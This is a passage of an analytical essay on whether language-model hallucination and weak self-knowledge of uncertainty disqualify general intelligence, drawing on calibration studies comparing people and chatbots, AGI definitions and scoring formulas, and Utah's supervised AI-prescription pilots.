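In *Metacognition of ChatGPT in confidence judgements* (2026), Yoshizawa, Onzo and colleagues asked 87 Japanese speakers 60 questions about Japan and asked GPT-4 the same questions 87 times. A third of the questions had two options, a third had four, and a third were open-ended, such as "What is the largest lake in Japan?" After each answer, the participants and GPT-4 rated their confidence from 0% to 100%.

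| Question format | People, right | People, confidence | GPT-4, right | GPT-4, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 73% | 72% | 87% | 95% |
| Four options | 73% | 70% | 88% | 97% |
| Open-ended | 52% | 56% | 78% | 93% |

GPT-4 was more accurate than people, but people judged their own accuracy much better. On the open-ended questions, people answered correctly only about half the time, and their confidence dropped to match. GPT-4 also did worse on these questions, but its confidence barely changed.

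Yoshizawa and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 lacks the robust metacognition that people have, or at least that its metacognition works very differently. Marcus's argument depends on this kind of contrast. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and other experiments have given less clear-cut results.

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) describes five studies run between 2023 and early 2025. People and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners, identified sketches in a version of Pictionary, and answered two sets of factual questions. One set had 22 questions about whether a number was higher or lower than a given figure, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). Participants estimated their scores on this set before and after answering it.

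| | Right, out of 22 | Estimate before | Estimate after | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

People predicted their total score well, but afterwards they thought they had done worse than they would have by tossing a coin. Their confidence in individual answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). Three of the four chatbots did slightly better on that measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet underestimated its score.

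People did far better with the sketches. Their AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.76 for ChatGPT-4. One likely reason is that people can feel whether a drawing reminds them of something, whereas hardly anyone remembers how many players hit one home run. Human self-knowledge seems to depend on having something to recall, or at least on noticing that nothing comes to mind.

Across all five studies, neither the chatbots nor the people were consistently better. In 24 comparisons of how far the estimated totals were from the real ones, the chatbots did better than people in 13, worse in seven and about the same in four. Cash and colleagues add that they compared average people with the best models on the market, since companies don't release models that fail.

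Newer models may also judge difficulty better. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, with a strong hard-easy effect. To measure difficulty precisely, the team had the models guess the age at which someone would die, given the person's sex and current age. The models also gave the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real probability can be calculated from US life tables.

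When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the real chance of being right was below 10%. Overconfidence varied widely between models. On the life-expectancy questions, those marketed as reasoning models had an average confidence of 53.5% and a success rate of 54.2%, while the ordinary chat models had an average confidence of 66.5% and a success rate of 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3 was the most extreme case, because its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. Each time a question became 10 points harder, its overconfidence grew by about 10 points, compared with an average of less than 2 points for the reasoning models.

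*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) compared models with earlier human data and found that the models' confidence was less sensitive to difficulty than people's. This fits the results for GPT-4 and the older chat models. I'd be reluctant to apply the finding to reasoning models, because their confidence followed difficulty closely when difficulty was measured with life tables. Models can calculate the odds for life expectancy, though, which they can't do for a half-remembered book title.

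### Judging news sites

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models decide whether a news site is reliable. Fifty Italian speakers with no training in fact-checking each chose five criteria from a list of six, ranked them and then looked at six Italian news sites. They could read up to two articles from each site before rating it on their criteria and giving a yes-or-no judgment of its reliability. Software agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps.

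The team then compared the verdicts on 27 sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose analysts rate news outlets. The agents rejected every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but also many that it considered reliable. People's verdicts had no clear relation to NewsGuard's.

The people and the agents both nearly always ranked factual accuracy first. The agents usually put transparent ownership among their top three criteria, and people often put it last. People cared more about manipulative language and professional writing. Loru and colleagues argue that the agents only approximate judgment, using word patterns learnt in training, and they call the resulting illusion of knowledge "epistemia". In a separate test on English-language sites, Gemini did nearly as well with only a site's address (F1 score 0.78) as with its homepage (0.86). The F1 score combines missed cases and false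 alarms.

So Gemini relied largely on what it already associated with the outlet. That may be a poor substitute for reading the site, but a journalist would also recognise most of the major outlets. In this experiment, the people who read the sites agreed less with the professionals than Gemini did.

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Marcus, Valerio Capraro and Walter Quattrociocchi, makes a stronger claim about this study, which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. They write that when the evidence was mixed, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while models gave confident verdicts even when the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. That would be strong evidence for the critic, but the experiment described in the study's paper did not measure confidence, and its final question allowed only yes or no. It shows instead that people and models used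 different criteria. The GPT-4 results from Japan support the claim better, though only for one old model.

People's judgment can also depend on things that shouldn't matter. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) compared how people and three recent models, including GPT-5.2, rated the logic of comments on news headlines. Labels attributing a comment to a human or an AI biased people's ratings more than the models'.

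### What a listener can hear

A speaker's doubt is useful to others only if they can detect it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested whether people can tell how uncertain a model is, using answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. They recorded the probability each model gave to its answer, then showed 122 people the question and the model's explanation and asked them to estimate how likely the answer was to be right.

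The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.60, little better than chance. The models' probabilities contained information about their errors that was missing from their explanations.

Longer explanations made matters slightly worse by raising people's confidence in the answers without helping them spot the wrong ones. But when an explanation began with words such as "I am not sure", people trusted it less. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that if this wording always matched the model's own probabilities, people's estimates would be better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

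*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that language models were often wrong when they sounded certain. About 15% of the answers GPT-4o gave with strong expressions of certainty were wrong, compared with 39% and 49% for two Llama models. The Llama models were about equally accurate whether they sounded sure or unsure, so a listener could learn almost nothing about their accuracy from their tone.

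Confidence can also spread from model to user. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment with 1,364 people in which participants who saw a model's answers and its stated confidence appeared to become substantially more confident themselves.

People's words can mislead listeners too. Someone describing a vivid but false memory of 11 September would sound sincere because they believe it. But the models in the Steyvers experiment had a warning sign that developers could show to users, and nobody can add such a label to a person's memory.

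### Where the analogy holds and where it breaks

The next table compares people and models on six points. The figures for models come from AA-Omniscience.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 40% to 55% false recall on misleading word lists | 5 to 37 false answers per 100 expert questions, for three leading models of 2026 |
| What they invent | Mostly details of their own past, or reasons for what they did | Mostly public facts, including whole references |
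| Warning signs | Confidence often falls with accuracy, but not for vivid memories | Internal signals that the wording often leaves out |
| Response to stakes | Withhold more answers when errors cost more | Abstain more, but usually too little |
| Correction | Often learn from experience, but may defend a false memory | Often give in at once, then forget the correction |
| Shared errors | Vary from person to person, with some exceptions | Tend to recur in every copy |

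The two frequencies can't be compared, because one set of tasks is designed to mislead people's memory and the other to exceed models' knowledge. The Japanese questions do allow a direct comparison. People failed to give the right answer to 48% of the open-ended ones, compared with 22% for GPT-4, so the critic's case can't rest on how often models are wrong.

The critic has a better argument in the kind of thing models invent. A student who misremembers a list of furniture may add one plausible word, such as "chair", while a model asked for Adam Kalai's dissertation supplied a title, a university and a year, all in the proper format. The photograph experiment shows that healthy people can be just as inventive about their own motives, but none of these experiments suggests that they make up whole references and believe them. The closest human cases are patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, and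 even their stories often contain real events.

The psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith found in 1996 that people who could decline to answer did so more often when errors carried larger penalties, as the threshold formula recommends, and that this made the answers they did give more accurate. Language models also abstain more as penalties rise, but for the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, the increase was too small.

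In a 1977 study, Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein found that people were willing to bet money on answers they were far too sure of. None of the direct comparisons between people and models varied the penalty for errors, so it's still unclear whether people or models would adjust better to it on the same questions.

In the Pictionary study, Cash and colleagues asked participants to estimate how many of 20 sketches they would identify, and afterwards how many they had identified, without revealing any answers in between. People got 12.4 right. They had predicted 13.1, and afterwards lowered this to 12.9. ChatGPT-4 got 12.5 right, but its estimate rose from 13.2 to 16.1. Gemini 1.5 Flash identified fewer than one sketch on average, yet raised its estimate from 10.0 to 14.4. People learned something about their performance from doing the task, while the two models seem to have learned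 nothing. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, made better estimates afterwards in both of the studies that included it, so this failure isn't a fixed property of language models.

People and chatbots also react differently to being told about an error. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch had students write down how they had heard the news. Years later, some of them remembered it quite differently. Seeing their original accounts didn't bring back the earlier memory, and some still preferred the false one. The chatbots that deBoer questioned gave in at once and then invented another source. Neither reaction helps much in finding the truth. But a lawyer fined for citing an invented case will probably check the next one, whereas a model's weights don't change when a user corrects it.

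Most pairs of chatbots tended to be overconfident about the same trivia questions, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.83. Gemini and Haiku were the exception. The overlap between people and chatbots depended on the subject. Their correlations were close to zero on the trivia questions, but they were overconfident about many of the same factual questions about life at an unnamed university.

Copies of a single model are more alike than any group of people. In the Japanese study, the standard deviation of average confidence was about 15 points among people and 1 point among the 87 runs of GPT-4. People can share errors too. Most of Roediger and McDermott's students raised their hands for several of the same missing words. Still, asking several people is usually a good way to discover that a fact is in doubt. Asking one model repeatedly may only produce the same mistake each time, and other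 people who ask it could get that mistake too.

None of this settles whether human and model errors have a common cause. Cash and colleagues warn that similar results don't imply similar processes, and Marcus and his co-authors make the same point with pigeons, which can learn to pick out photographs that contain people without reasoning as people do. A critic likewise can't conclude from different errors that models lack a capacity, because the capacity could work differently in models and fail in other places.

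The human evidence shows that people who can tell memory from invention in most situations can fail to in particular ones, without noticing. It therefore counts against a version of premise 3 that treats every unnoticed invention as disqualifying. It doesn't help the case for a model whose confidence is as high for its guesses as for its knowledge across a whole subject, as GPT-4's nearly was on the questions about Japan. Ordinary people knew less than GPT-4 on those questions but were much better at recognizing when they didn't know the answer.

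## Whether general intelligence requires reliable factual claims

Whether GPT-4's difficulty recognizing what it doesn't know counts against its general intelligence depends on premise 3, the claim that general intelligence requires the ability to tell truth from invention. The premise is partly about what "general intelligence" means, but people agree about many clear cases, and a definition that gets those wrong is a bad one.

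### The argument from human error

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who work in philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in *Nature* that current language models are already generally intelligent. Their article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, informally defines a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.

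Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make. Chen and colleagues say that leading models have passed the first two tiers, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

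*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes a brief argument that hallucination "does not in any case disqualify general intelligence". The reason given is that people also have false memories, biases and perceptual illusions, and often assert them with confidence.

1. People are generally intelligent.
2. People sometimes state falsehoods with confidence.
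3. So a system can sometimes state falsehoods with confidence and still be generally intelligent.

This argument is valid, so anyone who accepts that people make such errors but rejects the conclusion has to deny that people are generally intelligent. Some researchers deny this. Chen and colleagues call that view coherent but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI.

The weak step in Chen and colleagues' argument is applying its conclusion to language models. Someone who trips occasionally can still walk, but it doesn't follow that someone who falls at every other step can. The argument shows that perfection isn't required, but premise 3 requires a capacity, which people have to some degree. To defend models, Chen and colleagues also need to show that models have enough of it.

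Several commenters on Daily Nous noticed this gap. Elisa Freschi objects that "hallucination" covers two different things, since models make mistakes quite unlike people's. Another commenter points out that a philosophy professor could say roughly where their own answers were likely to be weak, and says a language model's errors are completely unpredictable. The claim about models is too strong, because GPT-5-mini was fairly good at choosing which SimpleQA questions to skip. But the comparison is the right one, because it concerns whether a speaker has any idea where their errors lie.

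The informal definition also creates a difficulty for Chen and colleagues. Recognising that one has no idea of the answer is a cognitive task that nearly every adult can do, so a model that could never do it would lack an ability their definition covers. The words "almost all" allow a system to miss some tasks but don't specify which.

### Judging by behaviour

Chen and colleagues also argue that we should judge machines as we judge other people, only by what they do and say. Salvaggio, in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), traces this approach to functionalism, the theory that something is a mind because of how it functions, not what it is made of.

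The philosopher Tim Maudlin responds on Daily Nous with an old counterexample, a look-up table large enough to produce, in principle, the right reply to anything a person typed. Nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that when we infer intelligence from someone's answers, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced them without help from a phone.

In *AI and the human mind* (2026), a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci argues that nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, whereas we know that language models work by predicting the next fragment of text. In his view, this is enough to explain what they do without supposing that they are intelligent. But the same argument would apply to people if neuroscientists ever fully explained how neurons produce speech, and such an explanation would hardly show that people had never been intelligent.

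Maudlin's objection is the more relevant one for hallucination, since a bluffing student and a confabulating patient can give identical answers. But an examiner can raise the penalty for errors or ask for a confidence rating, and the student and the patient will then probably behave differently. Chen and colleagues can therefore keep their behavioural approach if they use tests of this kind as well as olympiad medals.

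### What the term originally meant

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*. In a longer version, also released as the preprint *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the subject. They say artificial general intelligence originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, and that some writers have since weakened it to mean high scores on benchmarks. They list reliability under uncertainty, resistance to systematic failure and transfer between fields as central to the original idea, and a system that presents invented claims as facts fails at the first of these.

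The reply cites a study of medical AI by Gu and colleagues as evidence that benchmark scores can mislead. The models in that study remained accurate when key inputs were missing, which suggests that they were not relying on those inputs, but they became unstable when the questions were changed slightly. The reply's other main evidence is the experiment on news sites, which did not measure confidence.

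The history of the term "artificial general intelligence" supports critics less than they suggest. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and are usable almost anywhere that human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 as the title for a book that Ben Goertzel was preparing. The book describes systems that can solve many kinds of complex problem, learn to solve new ones, and have a reasonable degree of self-understanding. Neither definition mentions factual reliability, though a critic could argue that self-understanding requires a system to tell what it has learnt from what it has made up.

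Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus instead emphasise Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This definition is awkward for their argument because, under it, hallucination can make a system less intelligent but can't disqualify it. Legg and Hutter's formula adds up the rewards an agent can expect in every computable environment, giving more weight to simpler ones, so an agent can make up for failure in some environments by doing well in others.

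A better argument for including reliability under uncertainty doesn't depend on history. Suppose a traveller remembers that the last train home leaves at 23:10. She can look it up if the memory feels shaky. But if her inventions always felt exactly like her memories, she would have to check every detail of every plan or risk being stranded. This defect would impair anything she did that relied on memory, from cooking to running a business, so it would limit her general competence and not only her knowledge of trains.

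This is the strongest reason to accept some form of premise 3. But it supports requiring a system to recognise uncertainty well enough to act on it, rather than requiring it to be right. For example, a traveller who knows they don't remember any train times can look them up and still get home.

### Four points out of a hundred

Marcus also co-wrote "A Definition of AGI", in which Hendrycks and colleagues divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten, each worth 10 points. One of the ten is retrieval from long-term memory, with 6 points for fluency and 4 for avoiding hallucinations.

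Sample questions for the latter include one about the background to Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, a speech he never gave, and one about Hendrycks's birthday. Kalai and colleagues similarly asked a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, and it produced three different dates, all wrong.

To earn the 4 points, a system must have a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say what this rate is a percentage of. If it is a percentage of all questions, a system could pass by abstaining every time, and most adults could pass by admitting when they don't know the answer. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got 44% of the questions wrong, or 14% when it checked its answers first. This improvement would earn no points because 14% is still above the 5% threshold.

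The definition can support two very different conclusions about premise 3. It reserves the name AGI for a score of 100%. A system that was perfect except for its hallucinations would score 96%, so it would not be AGI, as the critic claims. But on this reading every other item is a requirement too. Keeping to a musical beat is worth 1 point, and hearing and working with sound is worth 10 altogether. A deaf professor would lose most of those 10 points, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence.

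Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that they are defining a target for machines, and they say that 100% represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list. That is a reasonable way to set a target, but most people would miss it, so a machine's failure to reach it can't show that the machine lacks the kind of intelligence people have.

If we treat the score as a scale instead, hallucination lowers it very little. GPT-5 scored 57%, and hallucination accounts for only 4 of the 43 points it missed, compared with 10 for storing new memories and 7 for speed. The project page of Hendrycks and colleagues gives scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for the leading models of late 2026.

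The paper acknowledges that the scale's equal weights are one choice among many, and that a total can hide a critical failure. A system could score 90% and still be unable to remember anything from one day to the next. The paper therefore recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total.

### Can strengths make up for weaknesses?

Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), objects that a plain average lets excellence in one ability make up for complete failure in another. He replaces it with a family of averages. If a system has scores s₁ to sₙ, each between 0 and 1, then

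M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the plain average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down further. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the n scores) as p approaches 0, and it equals the harmonic mean when p is −1. If a system scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another, its plain average is 62.5%, its geometric mean is 50% and its harmonic mean is 40%.

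Fourati's final score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. Because a score of zero would greatly lower the result, he replaces zeros with one millionth. He uses a slightly different version of the published scores, in which GPT-5 has a plain average of 58% and scores 24% on his measure.

The next table shows what hallucination contributes to these figures. Fourati published the results in the top row, and the other rows follow from his formula.

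| System | Plain average | Coherence-based score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as tested | 58% | 24% |
| GPT-5 with full marks for avoiding hallucination | 62% | 25–26% |
| GPT-5 with 30% for storing new memories | 61% | 55% |
| Perfect, but with no marks for avoiding hallucination | 96% | 95% |
| The same, if avoiding hallucination were one of the ten abilities | 90% | 38% |

GPT-5's fall from 58% to 24% comes mainly from its score of zero for storing new memories and has little to do with hallucination. Raising that score to 30%, a scenario Fourati considers, more than doubles the coherence-based result, while removing every hallucination adds less than 2 points.

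An otherwise perfect system that fails completely on hallucination loses only 4 points under the plain average and 5 under the stricter measure. The stricter measure falls so little because Hendrycks and colleagues had already averaged hallucination with fluency, which leaves the system with 60% for memory retrieval. If avoiding hallucination were a separate ability, the same failure would lower the plain average by 10 points and the stricter measure by 62. The verdict therefore depends on which abilities are scored separately, as well as on whether strengths may offset weaknesses. Fourati's appendix shows the same effect on a smaller scale. When he combines GPT-5's two scores for memory retrieval with a geometric mean, the result falls from 40% to below 1%.

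Fourati defends the stricter approach by pointing out that human abilities depend on each other. People with poor working memory, for example, tend to reason less well. If failing to notice one's own inventions held back everything else, as it did for the traveller, it would make sense to treat it as a bottleneck. GPT-5 doesn't fit that pattern well, because it got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing but none for avoiding hallucination. These scores show no sign of a bottleneck, although the tests may be too easy to reveal the damage.

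The 24% figure is also sensitive to the value Fourati substituted for zeros. If he had used 1% instead of one in a million, GPT-5 would have scored about 36%. He argues that 24% is realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, but the two scales aren't comparable, so the closeness of the scores is very weak evidence.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any scale that turns many abilities into one number is arbitrary, because someone could propose another that is about as plausible and gives a very different result. They think general intelligence depends on how many kinds of goals a system can reach and in how many kinds of settings, so a system can have more or less of it in many separate respects.

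They hold that bizarre mistakes do not by themselves show that a system lacks general intelligence. They compare the errors of image-recognition software, which might mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle, with optical illusions. People fall for illusions that would seem ridiculous to a creature immune to them, and we don't take this as evidence that people are unintelligent.

This is a good answer to anyone who relies on Marcus's imaginary chicken, but a weaker one to premise 3, because Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss failures on one task or a small range of tasks, while a model can make up an answer on almost any subject. But they also say that apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling. Apes make no factual claims, so if Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about them, general intelligence can't require reliable factual claims, though it might still require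 something more basic, such as noticing when one lacks the information needed to act.

### A book, an examinee and a patient

Three cases help to separate being right from being able to tell truth from invention.

The first case is a reference book without a single error. It is more reliable than any person, but it isn't intelligent. Chen and colleagues make the same point about a pocket calculator. This doesn't refute premise 3, which is that the capacity is necessary for general intelligence, not that it is sufficient. But the book also lacks the capacity, because its editors told truth from invention and it just contains the results. A very low error rate therefore doesn't prove that the thing producing the answers can tell the difference.

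Imagine an examinee who answers every question and never admits doubt, because the exam has no penalty for errors. Her answers are unreliable, but she knows which ones she made up, and she would leave those blank if the examiner started deducting points for wrong answers. She is clearly intelligent, so frequent confident falsehoods are compatible with general intelligence.

We would, however, start to wonder what was wrong with the student if she kept bluffing after the penalty was introduced, lost marks, and still couldn't say which answers were guesses. Our opinion of her intelligence depends much more on whether she can do anything about her wrong answers than on how many she gives.

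The third case is a patient with severe memory loss who confabulates about his recent past but still plays chess well. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and says that someone with such deficits can still be generally intelligent.

| Case | States falsehoods | Can tell truth from invention | Generally intelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
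| Perfect reference book | Never | No | No |
| Examinee who bluffs | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Patient who confabulates | Often, about his recent past | Not about his recent past | Most people would say so |

If the patient is generally intelligent, premise 3 can't mean that a generally intelligent system must always be able to tell truth from invention. A critic can answer that the patient has lost this ability in only one area. He still knows which pieces are on a chessboard, for example.

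To test this answer, suppose his condition spread until he could no longer tell whether he had worked out a sum or made it up, whether he had seen a road sign or imagined it, or whether his chess opponent had moved. He could hardly finish a game or look after himself, and few people would still call him generally intelligent. Premise 3 is therefore plausible if it means a complete loss of the capacity, but false if it means a partial one.

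The critic therefore has to show that models fail to recognize their own inventions so often that they resemble the imaginary patient more than the real one. Showing that they sometimes fail isn't enough, because the real patient does too, as does everyone else, less dramatically. GPT-5.5 makes up obscure facts but is very good at noticing when a document lacks a figure, so it looks more like the real patient in this respect.

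### An adult, an expert or an institution

How good the capacity has to be depends on whom we use for comparison. Chen and colleagues use individual people, and Johnson quotes Chen as saying that no person knows everything or solves every problem. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult and reject a standard that combines the knowledge of all such adults.

To match an ordinary adult, a model needs to know fairly little but must be fairly good at recognising what it doesn't know. GPT-4 easily met the first standard but failed the second on the questions about Japan. On the baseball questions and others like them, though, people's confidence predicted which of their answers were right no better than chance, so the second standard varies with the subject.

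We expect more of experts in their own fields. A cardiologist should know a lot about hearts and which cases to refer to someone else. But nobody is an expert in all 42 topics of AA-Omniscience. If we expect a model to match a lawyer on legal questions and a chemist on chemistry questions, we are comparing it with a large panel of experts. A model can do worse than that panel and still have broader competence than any of its members.

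Institutions are more reliable still, because they don't rely on any one person. A newspaper has editors, and a hospital has pharmacists who check prescriptions. Most professionals depend on other people to evaluate and correct their work, though Marcus and his co-authors count this dependence against language models. Needing a fact-checker doesn't make a journalist less intelligent, and it would be odd to judge a model's intelligence by the standard of a whole newspaper.

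According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues argue that demands for perfect reliability come from the industry's interest in profit. They also argue that these demands exceed what we ask of individuals. The second point is fair, but users have good reasons of their own to ask for more. One model may answer questions for millions of people, and its copies tend to repeat the same mistakes, so its errors can do as much harm as those of an institution. This is a reason to demand institutional checks before relying on the model, but it has no bearing on whether the model is intelligent.

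Marcus has a different answer to all comparisons with people. In the 2024 explainer, he says that AGI was never an attempt to recreate humans, so human failings don't excuse a machine. This is hard to dispute as a statement about what engineers should build, since people want a calculator to be better at long division than they are.

It is less convincing as a defence of premise 3, because engineers can aim for more than the minimum. A carmaker may aim to build a car that never breaks down, but a car that breaks down is still a car. And if people are generally intelligent, general intelligence can't require anything that people lack.

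Marcus could avoid this by using "AGI" only as the name of the goal, a machine that reasons reliably about most of the world, and leaving open whether models have the kind of intelligence that people have. The disqualification argument would then show that today's models are not the machines that he and others hoped for. This is a reasonable complaint, but it is compatible with everything Chen and colleagues say about human-level intelligence. He would also have to give up one of his favourite arguments, that no sane person would make up a chicken called Henrietta, because it is hard to see why human strengths should matter to the standard if human failings don't.

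### Being intelligent and being fit to rely on

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a system is generally intelligent with whether anyone should rely on it without supervision. A newly qualified doctor is generally intelligent, but hospitals supervise her work at first. People rely on pocket calculators without checking the answers, even though calculators aren't intelligent.

Utah has been deciding how far to rely on AI in medicine without taking a position on whether it is generally intelligent. In October 2026, the state allowed the company Nolla Health to have its AI write initial prescriptions for acne under doctors' supervision (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

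| Stage | What the AI does | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Proposes a prescription | Reviews and approves each one before the patient gets it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | Issues prescriptions itself | Reviews them afterwards, every day |
| Final stage | Issues prescriptions itself | Reviews a sample every week |

The pilot is open only to adults, excludes severe acne and oral drugs, and is due to end in October 2027. The AI uses photographs of the patient's face and answers to set questions to choose from treatments that people approved in advance, so it can't invent a treatment of its own.

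Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. At that rate, a physician would disagree with up to four of the first 100 prescriptions, though two competent dermatologists might disagree about as many. The stages also provide evidence that a single figure could not. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. After 600 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would be 0.5%.

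An earlier pilot in Utah lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an article from the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must check the first 250 renewals for each class of drug, after which reviewers sample about 10%. Success with one class doesn't exempt the AI from checks on another.

Experts may disagree even when approval is staged. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department stresses that such agreements suspend certain rules for 12 months to gather evidence and are not an endorsement of the technology. The law is also unsettled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not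 federal ones, and asked whether the acne system is a medical device that needs federal approval.

Even if Nolla's system proved safe enough to use with very little supervision, nobody would conclude that it was generally intelligent. A model could also be as intelligent as Chen and colleagues claim and still be unfit to prescribe acne cream. A lawyer who won't file a brief without checking the model's citations is sensibly deciding how far to rely on it, and doesn't need an opinion about general intelligence to do so.

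The critic can still connect the two. Utah can rely on the acne system because people decided in advance which patients it may treat and which drugs it may choose. Nobody can draw up such a list for an assistant that answers questions about everything. Either the assistant or another part of the product has to recognise when a question is beyond the assistant, and a system that couldn't do this would need supervision everywhere. So the capacity in premise 3 matters more as a system's uses become more general. But it matters as a condition for leaving the system unsupervised, and we don't require the new doctor to be ready to work unsupervised before we call her intelligent.
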